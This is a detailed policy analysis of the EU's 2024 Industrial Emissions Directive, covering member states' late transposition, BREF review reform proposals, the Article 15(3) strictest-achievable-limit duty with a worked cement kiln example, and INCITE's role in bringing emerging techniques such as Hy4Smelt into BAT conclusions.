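Some of the directive's deadlines do not depend on the reviews. As adopted in 2024, the directive gave most operators until 1 July 2027 to have an audited environmental management system, and energy-intensive plants until 30 June 2030 to publish transformation plans. Under every estimate in the table, new steel conclusions will come out after steelmakers have written their first plans.

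The transitional article also contained a drafting error, referring to plants that were within the scope of "the Directive" before 4 August 2024. If that meant the 2024 directive, which entered into force that day, there were no such plants. In December 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2025) set out a correction that names the 2010 directive instead. The meaning was clear enough from the context, but the start date of several duties depends on this sentence, and an operator might have tried to exploit the error.

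### All 27 member states missed the deadline for national law

A directive normally binds companies only once member states have written it into national law. They had until 1 July 2026 to do this for most of the 2024 directive. None notified the Commission of complete legislation by then, and on 25 September the Commission sent letters of formal notice to all 27, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

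A letter of formal notice is the first step in the EU's infringement procedure. Governments had two months, until late November, to reply. If the Commission is not satisfied with a reply, it can issue a "reasoned opinion", a formal demand to comply. After that, it can take the country to the EU's Court of Justice (M.G., 2026, *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas*).

M.G. also wrote that nobody had done anything, but the letters don't show that. A country that had passed most of the necessary laws would also have received one, because its transposition was not complete. Countries often miss such deadlines. In the same round, the Commission wrote to 26 countries about rules for hydrogen and gas markets, and to 20 about human trafficking. Still, a failure by every member state suggests that the directive is difficult to transpose, or that few governments treated it as urgent.

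The delay should have little direct effect on the reviews, because the time limits in Article 13 apply to the Commission and the forum and need no national law. It matters more at the end of the process, because an authority can hardly apply the new rules on permits if its country's law does not yet contain them. The ministries that have to write the legislation may also send experts to the working groups, so the two jobs could compete for the same people.

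The Commission also missed its deadline for the new guidance, which fell on the same day as the member states' deadline. The Commission can take a government to court for being late, and the court can eventually impose fines. The Commission faces no comparable procedure when a BREF or its guidance is overdue.

### Proposals for faster reviews

Environmental groups and industry disagreed about how to deal with the workload before the directive became law. The European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) put the average time from collecting plant data to applying the conclusions at 12.2 years. Ceramics will probably come fairly close to that. If operators sent in their data in 2021, soon after the kick-off meeting, and the last permits follow in 2031, the gap will be about ten years.

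The Bureau wanted working groups to collect data only from plants that already perform well. It pointed to the United States, where the minimum standard for existing plants in a large category reflects the average of the best-performing 12 per cent, and where regulators often rely on short emission tests, typically three runs of an hour each. Collecting less data would save time. But limits in EU permits often apply to daily averages all year round, and three good hours are weak evidence that a plant can meet such a limit. The working group also has to know which plants perform best before it collects the data. To identify them, the Bureau suggested using the monitoring results that operators already report to authorities, which seems workable if countries publish them in a comparable form.

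A bolder idea was to tighten the existing ranges automatically if the Commission had not published revised conclusions by August 2028, four years after the directive entered into force. Politicians would set the size of the reduction, called an "improvement factor", in advance. The Bureau mentioned 15 to 25 per cent as an example when discussing which plants to include in a review. At 20 per cent, the ceiling for nitrogen oxides from an existing incinerator would fall from 150 milligrams to 120. Companies that gain from a slow review under the present rules would have a reason to speed it up.

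The weakness is that nobody would have shown that plants can reach the new figure. A uniform cut would also be too strict for some sectors and too lenient for others, and it would invite lawsuits. Article 13 includes no such mechanism, so missing a time limit still has no consequences for anyone. A milder version might keep the incentive and avoid some of these problems, for example by requiring each operator in an overdue sector to explain why it could not meet the lower end of the existing range.

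The Bureau also suggested moving descriptions of common techniques, such as dust filters, into one shared document that the Commission could update often. Working groups would no longer have to debate the same filter for each sector. The document could contain default limits, such as 5 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, and a sector would have to prove that it needed a higher one. However, the existing documents that cover several sectors are among the oldest. A shared document would need its own staff and a fixed timetable, or it could become out of date for every sector at once.

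Of the Bureau's proposals, partial reviews are the one that has clearly made it into the draft guidance. The Bureau wanted the European Environment Agency, the European Chemicals Agency and INCITE to advise on where to use them. Their advice would make the choice of subjects depend less on which companies or governments lobby hardest.

Industry mainly warned against adding to the system's workload. BusinessEurope's *Revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive*, a position paper the European employers' federation wrote before the reform, described the Seville process as "already long and complex". The federation asked for evidence that the directive was the right tool before legislators added new sectors, and wanted greenhouse gases, energy efficiency and the circular economy to stay outside the mandatory permit requirements. It also proposed a fixed processing time for permits, which could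 shorten the wait after new conclusions come out.

Legislators went ahead with much of the expansion. They added battery factories and some mining, lowered the size at which pig and poultry farms fall under the directive, and allowed BAT conclusions for landfills. BusinessEurope's concern about workload was reasonable, because the battery review now occupies the bureau and national experts who could otherwise work on a document from 2007. But leaving new sectors out also has a drawback, because the EU expects many more large battery factories by 2030, and it is cheaper to set standards before companies build them than to make companies refit them later.

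In reply to such concerns, the European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that the Commission should "commit adequate resources" to the forum and the working groups, but did not specify a budget or number of staff there.

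## Setting limits at the strictest level a plant can achieve

Most BAT-AELs are wide ranges, so an authority can often cut a plant's permitted emissions substantially without waiting for a new BREF. For nitrogen oxides from an existing incinerator, the bottom of the range is a third of the top. Under the 2010 directive, authorities seldom did so, because a limit at the top of the range was enough to comply.

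The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimated that 75 to 85 per cent of emission limits in permits were at the lax end of the range or above it. The figure came from a nearly finished study of four sectors (glass, pulp and paper, non-ferrous metals and wood-based panels), and the quality of permits and access to them varied between countries. A guide to the reform on EUbusiness put the share at about 80 per cent of all permits, but a study of four sectors can't support a claim about all permits.

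An earlier study by the consultancy Eunomia, which examined 117 permits for cement plants in 2019, found a similar pattern. Where the conclusions gave a range rather than a single figure, 64 per cent of the limits were in line with the upper end, 18 per cent were above it and 18 per cent met the lower end. The 64 per cent probably includes some limits from the middle of the range, because the Commission's table sorts permits only by which end they comply with. Another assessment found no steel plants with limits at the lower end.

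Operators want as much headroom as possible, and officials are legally safe if they grant the top of the range but have to justify a stricter limit. The Flemish government told the Commission that it used the upper end by default and did not consider the lower end "for political reasons". In the preamble to the 2024 directive, legislators wrote that setting limits at the upper end put a high level of protection at risk and discouraged the cleanest companies from adopting better techniques.

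### What Article 15(3) requires

The European Union rewrote Article 15(3) so that an authority must set the "strictest achievable" limits for each plant. The operator must first assess the whole BAT-AEL range, including whether the plant could meet the strictest end. The operator must then demonstrate the best overall performance the plant can achieve with the techniques in the BAT conclusions. This assessment may take account of cross-media effects, where reducing one kind of pollution increases another.

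The authority bases the limit on that assessment. It can use the same averaging period as the BAT-AEL or a shorter one. It can also choose a different period or different reference conditions, but then it must check the monitoring results at least once a year to confirm that emissions stayed within the range.

The burden of proof falls mainly on the operator. According to the preamble, the limit should reflect the strict end of the range unless the operator demonstrates that the plant can only meet a laxer limit with BAT. The article itself requires a demonstration but does not say what follows if it is poor. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties of its own. An authority that responds to a poor demonstration by setting the limit at the strict end may therefore have to defend that choice in court.

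An operator whose plant cannot reach the bottom of the range does not need a derogation, because derogations apply only to limits above the range.

Some countries use general binding rules, which set conditions for a whole group of plants. During the 2023 negotiations, the Council of the EU clarified that such rules could replace case-by-case assessment. The final text allows this, but the member state must do the analysis instead, examining the strict end of the range and demonstrating the best performance the group can achieve. The plants must be similar in the characteristics that determine how low their emissions can go.

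The limit therefore depends heavily on which plants are grouped together. If one rule covers every incinerator in a country, old plants with no room for a catalyst will keep the limit high for all the others. Narrower groups avoid this, but each needs its own analysis.

### An example from a cement works

The 2013 conclusions for cement give a range of "<200–450" milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre for kilns with a preheater, which uses hot exhaust gas to warm the raw material. For ammonia slip, the ammonia that escapes unreacted, the range is "<30–50". Suppose a kiln removes nitrogen oxides by injecting ammonia without a catalyst, and its permit follows the old practice with a limit of 450. Its highest daily average is 380, so it has never had to cut emissions further to comply.

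For its assessment under Article 15(3), the operator runs the kiln at four ammonia doses and records the highest daily average at each. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical of the technique.

| Ammonia dose | Nitrogen oxides (mg/m³) | Ammonia slip (mg/m³) | Within both ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present dose | 380 | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | 280 | 30 | Yes |
| High | 240 | 45 | Yes |
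| Maximum | 200 | 70 | No |

At the maximum dose, the kiln gets down to 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides but releases far too much ammonia. The operator has shown that the kiln cannot meet the strict end of the range with its present equipment. That leaves the medium and high doses. The high dose removes another 40 milligrams of nitrogen oxides but adds 15 milligrams of ammonia, which helps form fine particles in the air and can damage sensitive habitats.

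Article 15(3) contains no rule for weighing nitrogen oxides against ammonia. An authority would probably set limits of about 280 for nitrogen oxides and 30 for ammonia, although 240 and 45 would be defensible in a town with high levels of nitrogen dioxide. The Netherlands already had a rule of thumb for existing plants, based on data from 30 reference plants, which put the limit 30 per cent above the lower end of the range. For this kiln, the nitrogen oxides limit would be 260.

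A limit of 280 is 38 per cent lower than the old one. The real reduction is smaller, because the kiln was already emitting less than its permit allowed. Suppose the kiln releases 300,000 cubic metres of gas an hour for 7,500 hours a year, and its average emissions change by as much as its highest daily values. It would then emit 225 tonnes less nitrogen oxides and about 34 tonnes more ammonia a year. The European Commission uses damage costs of roughly 17,000 to 55,000 euros per tonne of nitrogen oxides, so the reduction would be worth between 3.8 and 12.3 million euros a year, before subtracting the harm from the extra ammonia.

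A catalyst could change the result because it usually removes more nitrogen oxides and leaves less ammonia behind. The operator may have to consider buying one, depending on what "achievable" means.

### Technically achievable or affordable?

The Commission's 2022 proposal called for the "strictest possible" limits, consistent with the lowest emissions achievable by applying BAT, and already included the operator's assessment. During the negotiations "possible" became "achievable", and the final text also refers to the entire range, the plant's "overall" performance and cross-media effects. These changes make a limit in the middle of the range easier to defend. They do not completely reverse the proposal, because the Commission had said in its impact assessment that it did not intend to make the lower end mandatory.

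Environmental groups and manufacturers of engines and turbines disagree about what "achievable" means. The EEB's *NGO preliminary assessment of the European Commission's proposal* (2022) takes it to mean technically achievable. It argues that if BAT conclusions list a catalyst as an option, the authority should set the limit at the level a catalyst can achieve when used to its full potential. EUTurbines, EUGINE & EUROMOT's *Implementing IED 2.0* (2025) holds that the assessment must also cover economic viability and the balance between costs and environmental benefits.

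Each reading has some support in the directive. The definition of BAT includes cost, but for the sector as a whole, so the working group has already considered it by the time a technique appears in the conclusions. The directive mentions an individual plant's costs only in its rules on derogations. Taken literally, the directive would let an operator cite high costs to get a limit above 450 milligrams but not to get 280 instead of 200. That seems odd, and many authorities will probably take a plant's own costs into account. If they give those costs much weight, the new rule will change little, because almost any operator can show that meeting the strict end of the range costs more. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

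### How far the rule makes up for an old document

For most of the ranges in the 2012 glass conclusions, the lower end is 40 to 80 per cent below the upper end. Setting a glassworks' limit at the bottom of such a range instead of the top would cut its permitted emissions by that much, without new data collection or a vote. A full revision would take years and might not achieve as large a reduction.

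The European Commission expected much less in practice. It assumed that about 10 per cent of existing plants would move to the lower end. It calculated that five sectors, including cement, glass and large combustion plants, would then emit 51,000 tonnes less of nitrogen oxides a year, a cut of about 7.5 per cent from 679,000 tonnes. It valued this cut at 0.9 to 2.8 billion euros a year. The 10 per cent figure is an illustrative guess. The Commission also assumed that emissions fall in proportion to limits, but they may fall by less, as the cement example shows.

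The rule also helps less because most existing plants come under it only when their permits are next updated, often after new BAT conclusions. For those plants, the rule increases the effect of the next revision but does not replace it.

Old BAT conclusions are also harder to use for setting strict limits. To argue for one, an authority needs to know which techniques produced the low values in the range, and in what kind of plant. According to the preamble, BAT conclusions should contain this information, and the Commission acknowledged in 2022 that BREFs would have to present it more clearly. Until a revision supplies it, the authority will depend more heavily on what the operator submits.

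The rule also does little when a plant performs better than the whole range. An incinerator with a new kind of catalytic filter might average 35 milligrams of nitrogen oxides when the strict end of its range is 50. A limit of 50 would let it emit over 40 per cent more than it does now, and no other incinerator would have to go below 50. Other operators would not have to examine the new filter, because their assessments cover techniques "as described in BAT conclusions". The plant's results can influence other permits across the EU only through the next review or the separate rules on emerging techniques.

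The EEB argued that, under the proposal, a limit based on the full potential of a catalyst might be stricter than the lower end of the range, which in its view rested on outdated plant data. The final wording gives less support to this reading because it ties the assessment to the range. Authorities have other powers to set limits below a range, but they have rarely used them.

Some ranges have no firm lower end. For cement kilns, the lower end is "<200", so a kiln that emits 120 milligrams is still inside the range. An authority could reasonably ask why other kilns cannot match that, but it would have no published figure for the strictest end. An operator could treat 200 as the target and reduce emissions no further.

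### Industry's objections

Industry groups warned that a plant often cannot reach the lower end of the range for every pollutant at once. A joint position by BusinessEurope and associations for energy services, oil and gas, and district heating gave the example that reducing nitrogen oxides can increase carbon dioxide emissions. This is a good argument against a mandatory lower end, but a weaker one against the adopted text, which keeps the range and requires operators and authorities to consider such effects. BusinessEurope had asked legislators to preserve the flexibility of the ranges and the option to derogate, and the directive keeps both. The engine and turbine manufacturers now stress that the directive does not require authorities to choose the lowest figure.

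The cost can still be high. A 2017 study by the consultancy Ricardo estimated that it would cost the largest coal-fired and other solid-fuel power plants 0.6 billion euros a year to meet the upper ends of the ranges and 5.7 billion to meet the lower ends. About two thirds of the higher figure was for equipment to remove sulphur dioxide. The benefits were around five times the costs at the upper end and around twice at the lower end.

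At the upper end, benefits are about 3 billion euros for 0.6 billion in costs; at the lower end, they are about 11.4 billion for 5.7 billion. Going from the upper to the lower end therefore adds 8.4 billion in benefits for 5.1 billion in costs, or about 1.6 euros for each extra euro spent, which is less than the average return at either end. On these rough figures the stricter limits are still worthwhile, but the margin is small enough that costs would exceed benefits at some individual plants. The Commission warned against applying the results to other sectors.

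The new assessments will also create work. Nearly all the public authorities that answered the Commission's survey expected more administration, though they disagreed about how much. The Commission assumed 10 per cent more effort each time an authority reconsiders a permit, which comes to about 1,200 euros for the authority and 1,400 for the operator. The total across the EU, including new permits, is around 15 million euros a year.

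These amounts look too low. 1,400 euros might pay a consultant for two days, while the operator in the cement example would need several weeks of trials for just two pollutants. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the possible health benefits, provided that limits fall. The Commission was not sure they would. Its interviews with environment ministries suggested that most operators would submit evidence against a stricter limit before changing how they produce, and it recognised the risk of extra paperwork with no environmental gain.

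General binding rules and formulas like the Dutch one are the best way to reduce the workload. The Dutch authorities start from a fixed figure, and the operator has to show that the costs of meeting it outweigh the benefits. The authorities therefore do not need to negotiate every limit.

### Environmental groups' objections

Environmental groups worried most about who writes the assessment. The European Environmental Bureau welcomed the new duty as a potential "game-changer" but warned that operators might use their own feasibility studies to escape the strict limits. It asked what criteria the studies would follow, and whether independent equipment suppliers and environmental groups would check them.

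Legislators did not require such a check. The authority still makes the decision and can reject an assessment, as the Irish inspector in the Dublin case did when the operator's paperwork left out part of the conclusions. Authorities must also make public how they determined the limits in relation to BAT, and the public can now take part when an authority updates a permit after new conclusions. These safeguards are useful, but they work better against missing information than against selective data. In the cement example, an outsider could easily notice that the operator had not tested a high ammonia dose, but would find it much harder to tell whether the operator had tuned the injection system properly before the trial. A supplier of such systems would know what to look for, so the EEB made a good suggestion when it proposed independent suppliers.

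The other objection concerns derogations under Article 15(5), which allow limits above the range where a plant's costs would be disproportionate. The EEB wanted these derogations to expire within four years. It also wanted authorities to refuse them automatically if three or more plants already met the standard, and it proposed a fixed test for disproportionate costs, such as costs at least five times the benefits.

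The final rules are stricter than the old ones but do not go that far. An authority must reassess each derogation at least every four years, and cannot grant one that could endanger compliance with environmental quality standards, such as those for air and water. The Commission must also adopt a common method for comparing costs and benefits. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Industrial and Livestock Rearing Emissions Directive (IED 2.0)*, a briefing from May 2025, still lists weak standards for some techniques and the number of derogations as risks to the directive's aims.

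The duty to set the strictest achievable limit should not itself lead to more derogations, since a plant needs one only if it cannot meet the upper end of the emission range, and Article 15(3) does not change the upper end. Derogations are more likely to increase when the Commission publishes new conclusions with lower ranges.

### What authorities have to work with so far

National law will largely determine how the rule works in practice, and every member state was late in adopting it. Countries also start from very different positions. The Dutch authorities already applied the lower end to new plants before the reform and would have to change relatively little, while Flanders would have to give up its default. A representative of Sweden's environmental protection agency told the Commission that starting from the lower end would require a significant overhaul of the country's permitting,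 which puts the choice of technique ahead of the limits in the directive.

Draft guidance from Ireland's EPA explains how operators can apply for alternative limits or for less strict ones by derogation, but it still follows the article numbers of the 2010 directive. Operators now need guidance instead on how to test whether a plant can meet the strictest end of the range and what evidence will satisfy the authority. Without it, two similar cement works in different countries could submit equally honest assessments and end up with quite different limits.

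The EU is negotiating a package to simplify environmental rules, including those on industrial emissions. On 24 June 2026, the member states agreed a position that aims to cut unjustified administrative costs while keeping high standards of protection (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Συμβούλιο ΕΕ*, Cyprus News Agency). Governments that expect further changes to the directive have a reason to delay detailed guidance until the negotiations end.

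## How INCITE and the rules on emerging techniques bring in new technology

The duty to set the strictest achievable limit covers only techniques that BAT conclusions already describe. The 2024 directive set up the Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions (INCITE) to look for promising newer techniques and report on them to the people who write BREFs. INCITE has already proposed 18 techniques for the steel review. The directive also gives authorities more freedom to let plants try such techniques. But a new technique will still take a long time to affect the permits of other plants. One steelmaking process in development since 2021 is unlikely to count as BAT before about 2038.

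### Why data from operating plants miss new techniques

Emission ranges come from readings at many plants, so a cement works that installs a new kind of filter adds only one point to the working group's chart. The experts can't tell from that point whether the filter would work as well on a kiln with different raw materials. A technique used only in a demonstration plant usually doesn't appear on the chart, because the questionnaires go to commercial plants.

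This caution is reasonable because BAT conclusions apply to a whole sector, and a range based on one promising trial could force dozens of companies to buy equipment that fails. But the caution also leaves suppliers waiting for customers who have no obligation to buy. The old BREF chapter on emerging techniques, which had no legal effect on permits, did little to help them.

### From a supplier's form to a BREF

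INCITE is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which also runs the Seville bureau. Since October 2024, technology suppliers, operators and researchers have been able to register techniques on its online platform. A registered technique must protect the environment either better than established technology or equally well at lower cost, according to *INCITE* (2025), a presentation by the Swedish metals research institute Swerim. INCITE's staff screen each submission, and outside experts may then analyse it in more depth. The centre also searches for techniques itself, visits first-of-a-kind plants and holds workshops.

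A technique must also be fairly mature. The technology readiness level (TRL) runs from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in operation. At level 6, developers have demonstrated the technology in conditions like those in industry. At level 7, they have run a prototype in a real operating environment. The European Union set the minimum at "TRL 6-7", and INCITE's platform accepts techniques from level 6. The minimum appears only in the directive's preamble, not in Article 27a, which governs INCITE, so INCITE could probably examine a less mature technique if it had a good reason.

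A technique with a high readiness level works, but it may still be polluting or too expensive, so INCITE assesses environmental performance and economic viability separately. According to an INCITE leaflet, the criteria include greenhouse gases, other pollution, energy and water use, recycling of materials and safe use of chemicals. A technique can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, making steel with hydrogen avoids most of the carbon dioxide emissions, but producing the hydrogen takes a lot of electricity and water.

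Article 27a requires the centre to publish its findings, apart from confidential information, which only INCITE's own team may see. The Commission must then take the findings into account, but need not follow them, when it plans which BREFs to review and when it writes them. *BEST PRACTICE* (Jarnerud Örell, Sundberg and Blixt, 2026), a review of the centre's first 18 months for the Swedish steel industry, points out that the technical working group still decides whether a technique is BAT, an emerging technique or neither. The forum then gives its opinion, the committee votes and each permit is updated.

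A finding by INCITE does not change any permit by itself. If the centre concluded that a new burner halves the nitrogen oxides from cement kilns, every cement works in the EU would keep its present limits. An authority could cite the finding when it next updated a permit, and under Article 27 member states must encourage emerging techniques "where appropriate", but neither obliges an operator to buy the burner. Suppliers do not always know how a technology becomes BAT. At a water industry event in Barcelona, start-ups asked INCITE how theirs could.

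### What INCITE did in its first two years

The centre opened on 21 June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *INCITE, European Commission welcomes new centre to accelerate implementation of clean industrial technologies*. Its staff visited four Swedish companies and projects that September, before the platform was online. About 250 people attended its first workshop, on iron and steel, in May 2025. The centre held a second workshop that year, on cement, lime and magnesia (INCITE, 2025). A third, on PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals, drew more than 400 participants, according to INCITE. EU-BRITE (2026) announced a fourth, on pulp and paper, for 21 and 22 October 2026.

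INCITE's first annual report came out on 1 June 2026, about six months later than planned. In *Technical Report on Innovative Techniques*, Aries, Fereres and colleagues (2026) collected 563 demonstrator projects from across Europe that they had identified between 2020 and 2025. They screened several kinds of sources for techniques at technology readiness level (TRL) 6 to 7 or above in more than ten energy-intensive sectors, then studied steel and cement in more depth.

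About 366 of the projects, or 65 per cent, are in three sectors: iron and steel, chemicals, and cement, lime and magnesia. The Joint Research Centre's *Innovative techniques* (2026), a summary of the report, gives the combined share of steel and cement as 43 per cent, which leaves about 22 per cent for chemicals. INCITE left chemicals out of the closer study because the sector is so varied. It chose steel and cement for their high emissions, economic importance and many mature techniques. The Joint Research Centre also noted that the BREFs for these two sectors, from 2012 and 2013, were due for revision.

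Many of the techniques are close to the market. A third of the projects are at TRL 7 and 40 per cent are at TRL 8 or 9, including 28 per cent at TRL 9. The study found that the main barriers were permits, missing infrastructure such as hydrogen supply, and the difficulty of financing the first plant of its kind. The longer test period in the 2024 directive may help with permits, but better BREFs can't provide the missing infrastructure or financing.

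Decarbonisation is an aim of 71 per cent of the projects, while only 42 per cent aim to reduce other pollution. This limits how much the findings can contribute to BAT-AELs, because the directive generally does not allow permits to limit carbon dioxide emissions from plants in the EU's emissions trading system. Cleaner processes often reduce dust and nitrogen oxides too, since an electric furnace, for example, burns no fuel, but a working group that wants a lower range for these pollutants needs measurements of the reduction. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues also asked INCITE to cover all the environmental issues in the directive at its workshops, not only fossil-free production.

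The most direct contribution to a BREF so far is a separate report on steel, in which Aries, Retsoulis and Gonzalez Cuenca (2026) assessed 30 techniques for maturity, environmental performance, cost-effectiveness and cross-media effects, and proposed 18 for the review. It came out on 18 May 2026, about ten weeks after the review restarted. The survey form for the review, which the EEB returned in August, already cites it. The findings have therefore reached the working group early enough to influence which data it collects.

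INCITE has had less visible influence on the order of reviews. Aries (2024), who works at the centre, said in an early presentation that its annual report would recommend which BREFs to review first. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the work programme still followed the age of the documents instead of INCITE's findings, but the first annual report had not yet come out, so it was too early to judge. With so many documents more than twelve years old, age is a reasonable guide for now.

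### The techniques on the platform

INCITE's published list of techniques had 21 entries on 30 May 2026. At least one other technique had its own page on the platform but was missing from the list, so 21 is a minimum. All 21 were labelled "identified by INCITE", which means the centre's staff found them rather than suppliers submitting them. The label does not show how far INCITE has assessed a technique, so the 30 techniques in the steel report are a better measure of completed assessments.

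| Readiness level on the list | Techniques | Planned | Under construction | In development or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TRL 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| TRL 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| TRL 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Eight of the techniques are at TRL 9, the level for systems proven in operation, but none had a finished plant. One is HYBRIT, a Swedish process for making iron with hydrogen. Its pilot plant has produced more than 5,000 tonnes of iron since 2020, according to *Industry decarbonisation*, a page by Vattenfall, one of the project's partners. The full-scale plant in Gällivare is still being planned, according to LKAB, another partner. Some entries probably give the level that developers expect to reach by the end of the project. A working group that accepted these levels would overestimate how mature the techniques are.

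Fourteen of the 21 entries list decarbonisation as a purpose, and only six list lower emissions to air or water. The platform is therefore currently more useful for a factory's long-term planning than for setting new emission limits on pollutants such as dust.

### Emerging techniques in BAT conclusions

Under the 2024 directive, BAT conclusions also cover emerging techniques, so the committee of member states votes on those parts too. The conclusions can include the emission levels that a plant achieves with an emerging technique in normal operation. They can also include indicative levels for energy, water and material use, where the data are good enough and plants in the sector are similar.

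These levels do not bind a plant that uses ordinary BAT, because its limit still depends on the BAT-AELs. Suppose the BAT-AEL for dust were 2 to 10 milligrams and an emerging filter achieved 0.5. A plant with a conventional filter could still have a limit of up to 10, provided it could not do better with BAT.

The change still gives working groups a better reason to study new techniques, because the emission levels can now be used in permits under Article 27c. These levels also give an early indication of where the next range might be set, so some companies may resist listing a technique that they don't want to buy later. The new ceramics conclusions, due in 2027, will probably be the first to show whether working groups can agree on such levels.

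### Longer tests under Article 27b

New equipment often performs badly at first. Suppose an incinerator has a limit of 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides, and its operator wants to test a filter that should eventually bring emissions down to 35. While engineers adjust the filter, emissions might rise to 180 on some days. Without special permission, the operator would be in breach of its permit on those days.

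Article 27b lets the authority suspend the duty to use BAT and the limits based on it while a plant tests an emerging technique. The test may last up to 30 months, compared with nine months under the 2010 directive. At the end, the operator must either stop using the technique or achieve at least the BAT-AELs.

Nine months was too short for a full year of readings. With 30 months, an operator can spend half a year on adjustments and still record two full years of data, including the effects of seasons, fuel changes and wear. Those data are also far more useful to a working group than a few weeks of good results.

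People who live near the plant keep some protection during the test. The plant must not cause significant pollution, and the rules on environmental quality standards still apply. The directive's own minimum limits for incinerators also remain, because Article 27b does not suspend them.

Article 27b does not require the operator to send test results to INCITE or the Seville bureau. Reports of failed tests would be especially valuable, because they could save other companies from repeating them, but an operator or supplier has little reason to publicise a failure. Authorities could solve this problem by requiring a report to INCITE as a condition of the permission.

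### Six years to reach a better level under Article 27c

Article 27c lets an authority give an existing plant six years after new BAT conclusions, instead of the usual four, if the plant aims for the emission levels of an emerging technique. The plant then ends up cleaner than it would have been under BAT.

Whether this helps the environment depends on how much cleaner. Suppose a plant emits 150 tonnes of a pollutant a year, BAT would reduce this to 100, and an emerging technique would reduce it to 40. Assume that emissions stay the same until each deadline. In years five and six, the plant emits 50 tonnes a year more than it would with BAT. From year seven it emits 60 tonnes a year less. The time needed to make up for the delay is:

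2 × (150 − 100) / (100 − 40) = 1.7 years

The plant would have made up for the delay before the end of year eight. If the emerging technique reduced emissions only to 90 tonnes, this would take ten years, until year 16. On an eight-year cycle, the next BAT conclusions would have reached permits by year 12, so the plant would probably never make up for the delay. Article 27c does not require the authority to make this calculation, but it would be sensible to do so before granting the two extra years.

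The operator also takes a risk under Article 27c. Article 27b lets an operator abandon a technique that fails its test, but Article 27c has no such rule. If the new equipment does not work in year six, the operator may exceed its permit limits and have to buy conventional equipment in a hurry. Many operators will therefore prefer to test a technique under Article 27b first.

Few if any authorities can have used Article 27c so far. It applies only where BAT conclusions contain emission levels for an emerging technique, and the first conclusions under the new directive have not yet come out. Authorities also need national legislation, which every member state was late in adopting.

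### A steel technique from demonstrator to BAT

A blast furnace uses carbon from coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore, which produces large amounts of carbon dioxide. In Austria, the steelmaker Voestalpine, the equipment supplier Primetals Technologies and their partners are developing a process called Hy4Smelt that uses hydrogen instead, so the oxygen leaves as steam. Hydrogen flows upwards through very fine ore in two reactors, and an electric furnace melts the resulting iron. The process can use low-grade ore and does not need pellets, as existing hydrogen processes usually do.

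INCITE's *Hydrogen based ultra fine ore reduction combined with a continuous powered electric smelting furnace* describes a technology whose development began in June 2021 and whose demonstration project should end in September 2029 at TRL 8. The project's plant will make about 3 tonnes of liquid iron an hour, or 24,000 tonnes a year if it runs for 8,000 hours. The steel report lists eight new plants for making iron without blast furnaces, due between 2026 and 2030. Their average capacity is about 2.1 million tonnes a year, nearly 90 times as much.

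The dates below combine the project's schedule with the earlier estimates for the steel review. They are based on the assumptions that the next review starts eight years after this one and takes just as long, and that a company needs five years to finance and build a first commercial plant.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Development begins | June 2021 |
| Present steel review restarts | March 2026 |
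| Demonstration project ends | September 2029 |
| New steel conclusions, which could list the process as emerging | December 2030 to April 2032 |
| Next steel review starts | March 2034 |
| First commercial plant opens | About September 2034 |
| Next steel conclusions, which could list the process as BAT | December 2038 to April 2040 |
| Last permits follow | December 2042 to April 2044 |

On this schedule, the process could become BAT 17 to 19 years after development began, and the last permits would reflect it after 21 to 23 years. The estimate is optimistic in some ways. The commercial plant would open only months before the next working group began to collect data, so a delay of a year or two could make the process miss that review as well. The schedule also assumes eight years between sets of conclusions, but the gap between the 2012 steel conclusions and the next ones will be at least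 18 years. With another gap that long, Hy4Smelt could not become BAT until around 2050.

Even an "emerging" listing in the present review is uncertain. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues note that a technique can appear in the conclusions as emerging only if plants using it take part in the review's data collection. The Hy4Smelt demonstrator will probably have produced few readings by then, although the smaller pilot plant that preceded it may have some. The working group could describe the process but could hardly give an emission level for it, and without one an operator could not use the extra time under Article 27c.

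If the first commercial plant performed well, the working group could carry out a partial review of that process in the late 2030s without waiting for another full review of the sector.

Steelmakers can build such a plant before the technique has BAT status, and some may do so because of carbon prices. BAT status would not by itself force anyone to close a blast furnace, because the steel conclusions set separate ranges for different processes. Companies that decide to replace a whole plant may get extra time under the rules on deep industrial transformation.

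### How reliable the findings are

The Hy4Smelt entry also shows how little data there can be on a new technique. The developers forecast that in 2029 it will directly emit 163 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of iron, over 90 per cent less than a blast furnace. Electricity and other supplies would add another 272 kilograms. The entry contains no figures for dust or nitrogen oxides, which a working group would need to set a BAT-AEL. It gives a total project cost of 70 million euros and an estimated construction cost of 130 million, without explaining the difference.

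INCITE labels each figure as expected, estimated, measured in a pilot plant or measured at full scale, so readers can see how much to trust it. Weak figures do limited harm at this stage because they can't become binding without data from real plants. The main danger is that a working group could rely on them and spend its limited time on the wrong techniques.

Suppliers provide much of INCITE's information and have an interest in making their products look good. They also rate the readiness of their own techniques, and two companies can rate similar techniques differently. A favourable assessment may bring a supplier money, because INCITE wants investors and public funders to use its findings. The centre tries to correct for this bias by visiting plants, consulting outside experts and giving similar techniques a common readiness level in its annual report. Supplier bias can also be useful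 in a BREF review, because most of the data there come from operators, who will be bound by the limit and have the opposite interest. A working group that hears from both is more likely to arrive at a realistic figure than one that hears only from operators.

INCITE depends on suppliers taking part, and few in Sweden have done so. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues found that many did not know about INCITE, saw no benefit in registering or worried about trade secrets. Their project aimed to promote Swedish technology, so they had reason to stress the need for more outreach, but participation at two workshops supports their view. A third of the speakers at the steel workshop came from Swedish organisations after the project helped to organise them. The cement workshop, where nobody had done the same work, had no Swedish presentations.

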